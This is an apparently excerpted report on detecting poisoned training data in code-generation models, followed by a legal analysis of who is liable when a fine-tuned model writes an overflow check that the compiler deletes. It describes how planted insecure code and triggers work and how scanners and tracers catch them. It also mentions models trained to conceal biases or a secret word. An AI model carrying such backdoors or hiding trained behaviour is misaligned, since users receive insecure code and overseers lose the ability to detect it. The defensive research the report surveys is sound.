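*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, a tool for customers who can only send prompts to a model and so cannot retrain it. CodeScan relies on a poisoned model's tendency to finish the planted code once it has started writing it, even without the trigger.

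A CodeScan user names a weakness and supplies 20 harmless prompts that stop just before the relevant code. CodeScan adds one token to the end of every prompt, collects the model's completions, and repeats this with the next token in a vocabulary. It converts each line of the completions into a syntax tree and replaces variable names and constants with placeholders, so that two versions of the same code look identical. If one structure clearly dominates, a language model (GPT-5 mini) checks whether that structure contains the named weakness. If it does, CodeScan reports the scanned model as poisoned.

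The team tested CodeScan on 117 Python code-completion models, 90 poisoned and 27 clean. The main tests covered cross-site scripting, disabled certificate checks, and servers that accept connections from any network. CodeScan's F1 scores for these were 0.97, 1.00 and 0.98. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found, and a perfect score is 1.) Those scores correspond to finding the right planted code in 81 of the 84 smaller poisoned models. CodeScan raised false alarms on two of the 27 clean models, or 7.4%, but with so few clean models the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 23%.

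Most of this accuracy seems to come from the language model that judges the code. When Yan and colleagues skipped the structural comparison and sent all the completions to GPT-5 mini, the F1 scores were still 0.91, 0.98 and 0.98. The structural comparison mainly saved time, making the scan about three times faster.

CodeScan can find only those compiler-dependent idioms that its judge can recognise in source code. The user would have to name the weakness in advance, for example "overflow checks that rely on signed wraparound", and the prompts would have to show the variable's type. Naming a weakness would not help with the `sudo` backdoor, because its source code was correct.

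CodeScan also looks for a dominant pattern. If an unsafe check appears in 6% of completions, a set of 20 would contain about one, which CodeScan would probably treat as noise. It would be more likely to flag a model that writes the unsafe form in most of its checks. However, the base model might do the same, in which case the alarm would not show that the fine-tuning data was poisoned. Scanning the base model as well would help to check this.

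With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 prompts per token, a full scan for a single weakness would take 640,000 completions. CodeScan often finds something and stops sooner, but on a clean model it runs the full scan.

### Searching the dataset for bad examples

A company that has the training data can search it directly. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested three ways to do this when the poisoned examples contain no trigger. The training set had about 1,200 Python examples, each with a description and code. In 5% to 20% of them, insecure code that did the same job replaced the secure code, with the description unchanged.

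Two of the methods use the internal activity of a model trained on the data. Spectral signatures finds the directions in which the model's representations of the examples vary most, and flags the examples that lie farthest along them. Activation clustering splits the examples into two groups by their activity in the model's last hidden layer, and treats one group as poisoned. The third runs Semgrep, a static analysis tool that searches for known insecure patterns.

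The table gives F1 scores, using the best of three models for the first two methods. The last row is a calculation added for comparison.

| Method | 5% poisoned | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Activation clustering | – | – | – | 0.40 |
| Semgrep | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Flagging every example | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

At 20%, spectral signatures did essentially no better than flagging everything. Activation clustering did slightly better but was very unstable. On a completely clean dataset, one version of it wrongly flagged 61% of the examples.

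Semgrep was clearly the most useful. With 5% of the data poisoned, it found 35 of the 60 poisoned examples (58%) and raised 80 false alarms. At 20%, it found 149 of 240 (62%) and raised 38. Its F1 rose mainly because a larger share of its alarms were correct, while the share of poisoned examples it found hardly changed. Improta used small models and a small dataset, so the two methods based on model activity might work better on larger ones.

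Those two methods have a more basic problem with old C code because they assume that bad examples are a minority that looks unusual to the model. If 60% of a company's overflow checks are unsafe, the safe ones are the minority.

A simple pattern search should find most lines like `if (x + 10 < x)`, but you need the type of `x` to tell which ones are unsafe. A company can get the type from the compiler more easily than someone who scrapes public code, because it can usually build its own projects. It could also run a tool such as STACK.

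If the model learns to match the mix of safe and unsafe checks in its data, as the loss argument suggests, rewriting the unsafe checks the company finds in the safe form should work better than deleting them. Suppose the data contains 600 unsafe checks and 400 safe ones, and the search finds 60% of the unsafe ones. Deleting those leaves 240 unsafe checks out of 640, or 38%, while rewriting them leaves 240 out of 1,000, or 24%.

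Screening the fine-tuning data can't remove what the base model learned during pretraining. It also can't reliably remove checks that are safe only with the original project's build settings, unless the dataset includes those settings. A program that triggers an undiscovered compiler bug looks like any other correct program. Compiling the data with several current compilers would find some of these problems, but later compiler versions may create new ones.

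If the screener is a language model, its test scores can also be misleading. The detectors that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned did poorly on repaired code but could still score well when the harmless examples were unrelated programs. Training them to explain their reasoning reduced false alarms on repaired code, but they then missed more real vulnerabilities. A company should therefore test any screener on pairs of checks, one safe and one unsafe, that are otherwise identical.

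### Tracing a flawed output to training examples

Training-data attribution starts from a flawed output and looks for the examples that contributed to it. The simplest approach is to search for examples that resemble the output. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a tool called CodeTracer. A language model first describes the unsafe behaviour in a completion and extracts the relevant code. A second model, which turns code into numerical vectors, then finds the 500 most similar training files. The language model then checks whether each file contains the same unsafe behaviour.

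The team fine-tuned a code model on 80,000 ordinary Python files and, for most attacks, 20 poisoned ones. Across eight attacks and three vulnerabilities, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. Ten other tracing methods usually missed more than half. Each trace took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. Removing the files CodeTracer identified reduced the attacks' success rate to 3% or less, which is good evidence that it had found the cause.

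CodeTracer's false alarms matter more than the paper's figures suggest. In one test, it wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 ordinary files, a rate that the paper rounds to 0.00. But there were only 20 poisoned files, so about two out of every three flagged files were unrelated to the attack. Some of them may have contained the same unsafe code by coincidence, as they came from public repositories.

For overflow checks, CodeTracer would probably return a long list of similar lines whether or not they had influenced the model. Gao and colleagues knew in their experiments that the flaw came from the poisoned files, but a company with an unsafe overflow check doesn't know the source of the flaw. If the dataset contained more than 500 files with unsafe checks, the tool would also miss some by design.

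Gradient tracing tries to measure influence directly. A gradient is a list of numbers that describes how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect the loss on a piece of text. If g_train is the gradient for a training example and g_flaw the gradient for the flawed output, one small training step on the example changes the loss on the flawed output by about

−η (g_train · g_flaw),

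where η is the size of the step. When the product of the two gradients is positive, the loss falls, so training on the example makes the flawed output more likely.

A large model has billions of parameters, so storing a full gradient for every example is impractical. Reddy and colleagues developed SimpleLoRIF, which uses only the last four blocks of the network and compresses each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. With a small model, it processed 939,343 training examples in about an hour on eight high-end processors.

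The team tested the method on emergent misalignment, using the original insecure Python dataset and its secure control. They collected harmful answers to non-coding questions from two models fine-tuned on the insecure code, then scored every example by how closely its gradient matched the gradients of the harmful answers. They reported the results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

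| Model | After fine-tuning | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, with the other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.865 | 0.431 | 0.832 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.604 | 0.552 | 0.247 |

The Mistral result is fairly convincing because the signal was absent before fine-tuning. The Qwen result is much weaker because a smaller Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.590 without insecure fine-tuning, almost as high as the fine-tuned model. The value of 0.247 is worse than guessing because the method gave the secure example the higher score about three times out of four.

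An AUC of 0.865 is also too low to justify blaming individual examples. Suppose the scores of secure and insecure examples follow bell curves of equal width. A cutoff that wrongly flags 5% of the secure examples would catch about 47% of the insecure ones. If only one example in 100 were insecure, about 9% of the flagged examples would actually be insecure.

Tracing an overflow check might be easier, because the output and the training examples would contain nearly the same line. But the same check is correct on an unsigned variable, and a training example that uses it that way could have a very similar gradient.

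Either tracing method is best used to produce a list of suspected examples. To confirm them, the company could remove those examples, retrain the model, and compare it with one trained after removing the same number of similar examples at random. Reddy and colleagues did something similar with a general chat dataset. Removing the 20% of examples most aligned with unsafe answers reduced the success rate of one attack on a small Llama model's safety training from 38% to 30%. When they removed 40%, the rate was 39%, so removing more data is not always better.

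### Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

The model may contain clues about its training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a method that compares the original and fine-tuned models' activations, the numbers each model computes internally, on random web text. The method averages the differences over the first five tokens of 10,000 texts and translates the result into related words. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", although the web text was unrelated to food.

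The researchers gave these clues to an AI agent that could also question both models. This agent identified the general subject of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only ask questions. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the signal. A company's code contains much more than overflow checks, so this method would probably miss them.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the models' outputs instead. Before choosing a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Over the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, Diff Mining finds the 100 tokens whose logits rose most after fine-tuning and counts which tokens appear most often. It outperformed the activation method at every dilution tested, up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data.

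They also tried it on a model that other researchers had trained to have 52 biases and then to conceal them. The top tokens pointed to at least a third of the biases, including some about programming. For example, "Kotlin" was near the top of the list, and one bias was against a particular feature of the Kotlin language. An investigator who saw that word would know where to look but not what the bias was. An unsafe overflow check would be harder to spot, because it consists of tokens such as `if`, `+` and `<` that appear throughout C code.

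If the company already suspects overflow checks, it can use the logits more directly by giving both models the same unfinished programs, each ending in `if (x`, and calculating how likely each model is to continue with the unsafe form and with the safe one. A rise in the unsafe form's share from 30% to 60% would show that fine-tuning had shifted the model's preference. This should require far fewer prompts than counting flawed programs, because each prompt gives a probability for each model instead of a yes or no. The comparison would not show how often the models write a check at all, or whether a compiler would delete it.

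A newer approach produces descriptions in sentences. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used a pair of networks. The first describes a model's activations in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. They applied the first network to the difference in activations between original models and versions fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. Its descriptions included most of the secret words. On models with emergent misalignment, the method did better than questioning the model but worse than the best existing techniques. A secret word is also a much simpler target than a habit in how a model writes comparisons.

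### Which methods are open to outside users

| Method | Access needed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Training on two versions of the data | The dataset, and the ability to fine-tune the base model | Whether the unsafe checks raise the rate of vulnerable programs |
| CodeScan | Ability to send many prompts | Whether the model consistently writes a named weakness |
| Semgrep or another static screener | The dataset | Which examples match known unsafe patterns |
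| CodeTracer | The dataset and a flawed output | Which examples resemble the output |
| Gradient tracing | The dataset and the model's weights | Which examples probably made the output more likely |
| Diff Mining | Logits from both models | Which words or topics became more likely |
| Comparing activations | Weights of both models | Which topics the fine-tuning data probably covered |

A company that fine-tuned an open model can use all of these methods if it kept the data. A company that used a commercial fine-tuning service has the data but usually not the weights, so it can't trace gradients or compare activations. Some services return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, which may be enough to compare the safe and unsafe forms of a check.

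A customer of that company usually has neither the data nor the weights. If the base model is public, the customer can give it the same tasks and compare how often the two models write vulnerable code. A difference would suggest that something changed after the base model's release, but the change could be the fine-tuning or hidden instructions that the company adds to each prompt.

Obtaining the dataset would help only partly. None of the released datasets that *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* examined recorded whether a person or a model wrote each sample, and none came with evidence that it was unaltered. A customer could search such a dataset for unsafe checks but could not confirm that the model was trained on that version.

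## Who is responsible for the vulnerability

Suppose a firm that makes home backup devices fine-tunes a supplier's model on its old C code. An employee asks the model for a function that reads backup files, and the model writes `if (x + 10 < x) abort();`, with a signed `x`. The employee accepts it, the tests pass, and the compiler deletes the check from the release build. An attacker later sends a customer's device a file with a length field of 2,147,483,640, takes control of the device and deletes the customer's family photos.

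Six parties besides the attacker played a part in the vulnerability: the author of the old code, the model's supplier, the team that fine-tuned the model, the employee, the firm as seller of the device, and the compiler's maintainers. Calling a party responsible could mean that it deserves blame, that it broke a contract, or that a court can make it pay. A party can be responsible in one sense but not another. For example, a court may order a blameless seller to pay compensation but not a careless programmer.

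### The older dispute over deleted checks

The 2007 argument between felix-gcc and GCC's maintainers is an example of a wider disagreement. Xu and colleagues write that compiler developers expect programmers to follow the language standard and understand its assumptions, while programmers may wrongly assume that their code is secure.

GCC's maintainers have a reasonable case. The standard is public, and an optimiser cannot distinguish a security check from any other redundant comparison. Anyone who wants signed integers to wrap around can use `-fwrapv`. If GCC alone kept the check, the same source would still be unsafe when built with other compilers.

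Programmers can argue that the rules are too hard to follow. Xu and colleagues count more than 200 rules on undefined behaviour in the C standard, about 180 of which might lead to compiler-introduced security bugs. Baev's team found that compilers appear to use far fewer of these for optimisation, but a programmer can't know which ones a future compiler will use. Compiler maintainers could also protect every program at once by changing a default setting, and measurements by Popescu and Lopes suggest that most programs would lose little speed.

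Xu and colleagues asked their 62 survey participants to divide the responsibility on a scale from 1 (entirely the programmer's) to 9 (entirely the compiler's), with 5 as neutral. The average was 5.81 for bugs caused by undefined behaviour and 5.87 for bugs like the deleted `memset`, so on average participants blamed the compiler only slightly more than the programmer. The paper reports only averages, so most participants may have chosen the middle or they may have split into two camps. Only two of the 62 gave their role as compiler developer or maintainer, which could explain why the averages lean towards blaming the compiler.

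The survey's participants had an average of seven years' experience with C, but only 41.9% knew about these bugs. Because the sample was small, the true share among similar programmers could be anywhere from about 30% to 54%. The same share of participants, 41.9%, did not know that compilers offer options to prevent such bugs, and nearly half had heard of the options but didn't know the details. It would be harsh to call the employee unusually careless for missing something that most of these programmers didn't know. For the same reason, the firm should not have relied on ordinary code review to catch it.

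### What each party knew and could have done

Blame usually depends on what people knew, or should have known, and on how easily they could have prevented the harm.

| Party | What it could have known | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the old code | That signed overflow is undefined | Compare `x` with `INT_MAX - 10` |
| Model supplier | That models often write integer flaws, but not what was in the firm's data | Train and test the model on optimised builds |
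| Fine-tuning team | What the data contained and how the firm builds its code | Rewrite the unsafe checks, and test the model before and after |
| Employee | The type of `x`, and perhaps the rule | Rewrite the check |
| Firm as seller | The compiler, its version and its settings | Test extreme values on the release build, or use `-fwrapv` |
| Compiler maintainers | That many programmers rely on such checks | Keep the checks by default |

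The programmer who wrote the old code has a good excuse. The check may have worked with the compilers of the time, or the original project may have used `-fwrapv`, and few programmers twenty years ago could have expected a model to copy their habits into a new product. The excuse is weaker if the programmer wrote the line after CERT/CC's 2008 warning. Someone who planted the vulnerable line to attack the firm has no excuse, though the firm may never identify that person.

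One practical reason to hold the supplier responsible is that a single improvement to its model would reach every customer. But the supplier did not choose the firm's data and does not know which compiler the firm uses. The blame it deserves depends partly on how often its model wrote such checks before fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning team knew the data best and could have searched it for unsafe checks. Nobody has tested whether a model learns these particular checks from such data, but that is a weak excuse, because models have learned other flaws this way and searching for one short pattern takes little effort.

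The employee was the last person to read the line, but may not have known the C standard well enough to spot the vulnerability. The employee would deserve more blame if they had ignored a warning or skipped a review that the firm required.

The firm, as seller, seems the most blameworthy. It controlled the release build and could have tested it. One compiler option would have preserved the check, whether a person or a model wrote it. The firm also profits from the device and can spread the cost of insurance over all its customers. The flaw has been public knowledge for almost two decades, which weakens the firm's best defense, that no seller can test for everything.

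If the compiler had miscompiled the code, blame would shift from the firm to the compiler's developers, because they would have made the mistake. The firm would still be to blame if somebody had already reported the bug, as happened with the one used in the `sudo` backdoor, and the firm had kept using the affected version.

Several parties can be fully to blame for the same harm. The team that prepared the training data might have prevented the attack by cleaning it, and the team that released the software might have prevented it by testing the release build. The fact that one team could have prevented the attack does not excuse the other.

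### The customer's claim in Europe

The main European law on such claims is the EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. It covers products that first go on the market after 8 December 2026. Products sold earlier remain under a 1985 directive. We assume here that the firm first sells its device in January 2027, so the new rules apply.

EU countries must write the Directive into their own laws by 9 December 2026, and many are likely to be late. With less than four months to go, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and another twelve countries had drafts, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's parliament was due to vote on 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026) and passed the law that week (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026).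 If a country misses the deadline, a customer there generally can't rely on the Directive itself against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

The Directive imposes liability without fault. The customer has to prove that the device was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it. The customer does not have to prove that the firm was careless or that a model wrote the check. The difficulty of tracing a flaw to its training data therefore hardly affects the customer's claim against the firm.

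Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a device is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The directive's recitals, explanatory notes that guide its interpretation, confirm that a security vulnerability can make a product defective. According to the recitals, the firm's liability does not shrink because an attacker exploited the flaw, and a warning that the software may contain errors does not make a defective product safe. The firm also can't exclude its liability through its terms of sale. However, a court may reduce the compensation if the customer negligently failed to install an update that would have stopped the attack.

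The customer's case would probably go like this:

1. The customer presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a security researcher's report on the attack.
2. The court orders the firm to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. This could include the source code, the compiler version and the build settings. If the firm refuses, the court presumes that the device is defective.
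3. An expert builds the program with and without optimisation and shows that the check is missing from the release build.
4. The court presumes that the defect caused the damage if damage of that kind typically results from such a defect. Deleted files would probably qualify, since an attacker who controls a backup device can delete what is on it.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the customer only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The recitals list machine learning as one source of complexity and do not require claimants to explain how an AI system works. The firm can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals may extend this easier rule to more claimants. The Directive does not expressly allow countries to vary the rule, so courts may have to decide whether they can.

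The firm's defences don't fit the scenario well. It could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, and published warnings about deleted overflow checks are much older than the device. The defence might work for an undiscovered compiler bug, although the customer could reply that differential testing would have found it. In Finland, according to Reed Smith, the defence will not be available.

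The Directive does not let a manufacturer escape liability by arguing that a device was safe when sold if the defect comes from a software update within the manufacturer's control. Suppose the original compiler kept the check, but a newer compiler removed it when the firm rebuilt the same source for an update. The firm would be liable for the resulting vulnerability even though its source code had not changed.

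### Losses that the Directive does not cover

The claim depends heavily on what the attacker did. The Directive compensates only individuals, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| What happens to the customer | Compensation under the Directive |
|---|---|
| The attacker deletes family photos that have no backup | Yes, for resulting financial losses, including the cost of recovering the photos |
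| The attacker deletes photos that the customer can download again at no cost | Probably none, because there may be no financial loss |
| The attacker deletes files that the customer also uses for work | No |
| The attacker publishes the photos | Not for the loss of privacy itself, though data protection law may help |
| The attacker uses stolen passwords to empty a bank account | No, because this is a purely financial loss |
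| The device overheats and burns down the kitchen | Yes, but not for the device itself |

Compensation for distress over the lost photos depends on national law. If the publication of photos caused a medically recognised psychological illness, the customer could try to claim for personal injury.

These limits exclude much of the harm that software vulnerabilities usually cause, including stolen data, stolen money and interruptions to business. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent. The Directive would not change that, because the losses are financial. A dental practice that lost its patient records because of the same deleted check would have to claim in contract or negligence.

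### Claims against the model's supplier

The customer might prefer to sue the supplier, for example if the firm has gone bankrupt. The Directive counts software as a product, including software used through the cloud, and its recitals treat the providers of AI systems as manufacturers. But the model contributed a line of text to the device, and Recital 13 excludes information from the definition of a product. Its examples include e-books and "the mere source code of software".

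On this reading, the supplier delivered only information, and the firm created the product when it compiled the code. The compiler removed the check during that same step. The customer could answer that the Directive's binding articles list software as a product without excepting source code, and that a recital cannot override them. That argument has some force, but a court might well read the recital as explaining what "software" means.

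The customer could instead argue that the coding model itself is the defective product. The court would have to decide how often a coding model may write an unsafe check before it is less safe than people can expect. The customer would also have to connect the model to the lost photos, although an employee, a test suite and a compiler came in between. No court has decided either question under the Directive, which does not apply until 9 December 2026.

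Fine-tuning matters more if a separate company did it and sold the resulting model to the device maker. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then sells it counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. If product safety law doesn't define "substantial" for the product, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also create a hazard, or increase or change the nature of an existing one.

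Ordinary fine-tuning may fail the first condition, because a supplier that sells fine-tuning as a service can hardly claim that it didn't foresee fine-tuning. The Directive also treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised it. A supplier whose customers fine-tune models through its service could therefore remain liable for the result, if the model counts as defective. A supplier that only published a model's weights is less likely to be liable, although an open licence that permits modification might count as authorisation.

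A company that substantially modified a product can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part it did not change. Fine-tuning can alter parameters throughout a network, so this rule suits it less well than it suits a washing machine with a new motor. The company's best evidence would probably be a test showing that the original model wrote the unsafe check as often as the fine-tuned one.

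If the firm pays the customer and then tries to recover the money from the supplier, the cause of the flaw matters. Comparing the original and fine-tuned models gives only a probability that fine-tuning caused this particular flaw. Assuming that fine-tuning prevented no flaws, it counts as the cause under a more-likely-than-not standard only if it more than doubled the rate of flaws. Some American courts have used the same reasoning in cases about toxic chemicals. The recitals note that national law in Europe often requires a high degree of probability. If that meant 90%, the rate would have to rise to ten times the original model's.

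Compiler maintainers are the least likely to pay. The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it protects volunteers who work on GCC or LLVM, and would also protect a volunteer who wrote the old C code. A company that sells a compiler lacks this protection and couldn't defend the deletion by citing the C standard, because the relevant defence covers only defects that result from compliance with legal requirements, and the standard is not a law. The customer would still have to persuade a court that a compiler is defective when it does what the language allows.

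### Security rules and the AI Act

European law also imposes security duties that apply even if nobody suffers damage. *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, covers hardware and software products. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Jones Day in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), so its design rules do not cover a device sold only in January 2027. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours began on 11 September 2026, and NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that it is in force. The firm would therefore have to report the attack once it learned of it, whoever was to blame for the check.

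From December 2027, the European Union's *Annex I Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2024) will require manufacturers to ensure that products are "designed, developed and produced" with an appropriate level of cybersecurity. The word "produced" arguably includes compilation, so safe-looking source code would not be enough. Manufacturers must also take care that third-party components do not weaken the product's security. This duty may not directly cover the model and the compiler, because they are tools rather than components of the product, but the general requirement applies to what they produce.

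The two laws may treat source code differently. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the Cyber Resilience Act covers source code licensed commercially, but generally not code shared publicly without commercial intent. A company that sells generated C code might therefore have security duties under one law while arguing under the other that it supplied only information. The laws are also connected. If the device maker breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the customer suffered, a court hearing the customer's claim must presume that the device is defective unless the maker proves otherwise.

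The EU's AI Act would probably have little effect on the scenario. It places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and in July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies such a model becomes a provider itself. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For a model of a given size, computing power is roughly proportional to the number of tokens processed. If the supplier trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, and the firm made three passes through 10 million lines of C at ten tokens per line, the firm's fine-tuning used about 0.002% of the computing power of the original training.

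Even a company that exceeded the threshold would mainly have to document its changes, publish a summary of its training data and follow copyright rules. These duties do not determine who compensates the customer.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including those by businesses, so it might have helped the dental practice. In October 2026 the European Parliament argued about reviving it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers, while the centre-right thought the AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay. In the scenario,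 that comparison fits the backup device better than the model, and the device's manufacturer is already liable.

The harder problem is how to divide responsibility among the companies that develop, modify and use a model. Brando Benifei, a member of parliament, discusses it in an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Stanciuc writes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. A law limited to autonomous attacks would not cover a model that only wrote code with a faulty check.

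### Negligence and product liability in the United States

American liability law comes mainly from the states, so the result would depend on where the customer sued. To prove negligence, the customer must show that the firm had a duty to take care, that it failed to do so, and that this failure caused the damage. Unlike a claim under the Directive, a negligence claim depends mainly on the firm's conduct.

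Courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent, an approach that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose it would cost the firm $20,000 to turn on `-fwrapv` and retest the device, and that an attack would cause $5 million in damage. If the chance of an attack is 1%, the expected loss is $50,000 and the firm should have taken the precaution. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is $5,000 and the formula excuses the firm. Nobody has measured this probability for deleted overflow checks, so expert witnesses could easily disagree about it.

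The customer could also claim strict product liability, which does not require carelessness. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, and some have drawn a line similar to the one in recital 13. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one. In an early ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the design of a chatbot app to proceed, but distinguished the app's design from the ideas it expressed.

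These cases suggest that the compiled device is an easier target for a liability claim than the model's output. A generated line of C is like a sentence in a book in that it informs the employee who reads it, but it is also like a working part because the firm puts it directly into a machine.

Many states also bar tort claims for purely financial losses, which would leave most business customers with only contract claims. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers. It would also treat some companies that substantially modify a system as developers. As in Europe, courts would have to decide whether a modest amount of fine-tuning counts as substantial modification.

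### Contracts and open-source rules

The firm's claim against the supplier depends first on their contract. Large model suppliers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have typically promised in their standard business terms to defend customers against claims that the model's output infringes copyright or other intellectual property. That promise often has exceptions for problems that come from the customer's own data, and it does not cover insecure code. The same terms usually disclaim any guarantee that the output is correct, leave the customer to review it, and cap the supplier's total liability. Under terms like these, the firm would probably recover little or nothing for the deleted check. It would need to negotiate a specific promise, for example that the supplier tests its models on optimised C programs.

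Such terms bind the firm but not the customer who lost the photos. If the supplier were liable to the customer under the Product Liability Directive, no contract could remove that liability, though a contract could affect how the companies divide the cost afterwards. The Directive allows small software companies to agree that a manufacturer who uses their component will not try to recover money from them. Large model suppliers do not qualify, so national law would determine whether a similar agreement protects them.

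Open-source projects have had to decide who is responsible for code that nobody sells. The Linux kernel's guidance on AI coding assistants makes the human contributor responsible for reviewing generated code. AI agents may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit a change. Contributors should name the model and its version in an "Assisted-by" line, which could later help someone trace a flaw. Basic tools such as GCC should not be listed there, so the line would not record which compiler the contributor used.

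A kernel contributor is responsible to the project for answering questions and fixing mistakes, but the kernel's licence disclaims any warranty to users. Some projects, including Gentoo and NetBSD, have restricted AI-generated contributions more severely than the kernel does, partly because of copyright. These restrictions would keep out a model's unsafe checks if contributors obeyed them, but not the same checks written by people.

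### What each claim requires

The same deleted check can lead to several disputes, and each one needs different evidence.

| Claim | What someone has to show | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | That the party knew or should have known of the risk and could reasonably have prevented it | Warnings, training, review records |
| Breach of contract | That the party broke a promise, and that the contract does not exclude the loss | The terms in force at the time |
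| Negligence | That the party owed a duty of care and its carelessness caused the damage | Test plans, industry practice, the cost of precautions |
| EU product liability | That a defect caused damage of a covered kind | The device, its source code, the compiler and build settings |
| Breach of the Cyber Resilience Act | That the manufacturer failed to meet a security or reporting duty | The risk assessment, incident reports |
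| The firm's claim against the supplier under the Directive | That the supplier is also liable for the same damage | The original and fine-tuned models, the dataset, test results |

The firm holds most of this evidence, and could lose some of it without noticing. If the firm keeps the source code but not the compiler version, an expert may be unable to reproduce the build in which the check is missing. If the supplier withdraws the original model, the firm may be unable to show how that model behaved before fine-tuning. Reed Smith advises companies to identify now where they keep their design, testing and update records. For a firm that fine-tunes models, those records should include the dataset, the model version and the build settings for every release.
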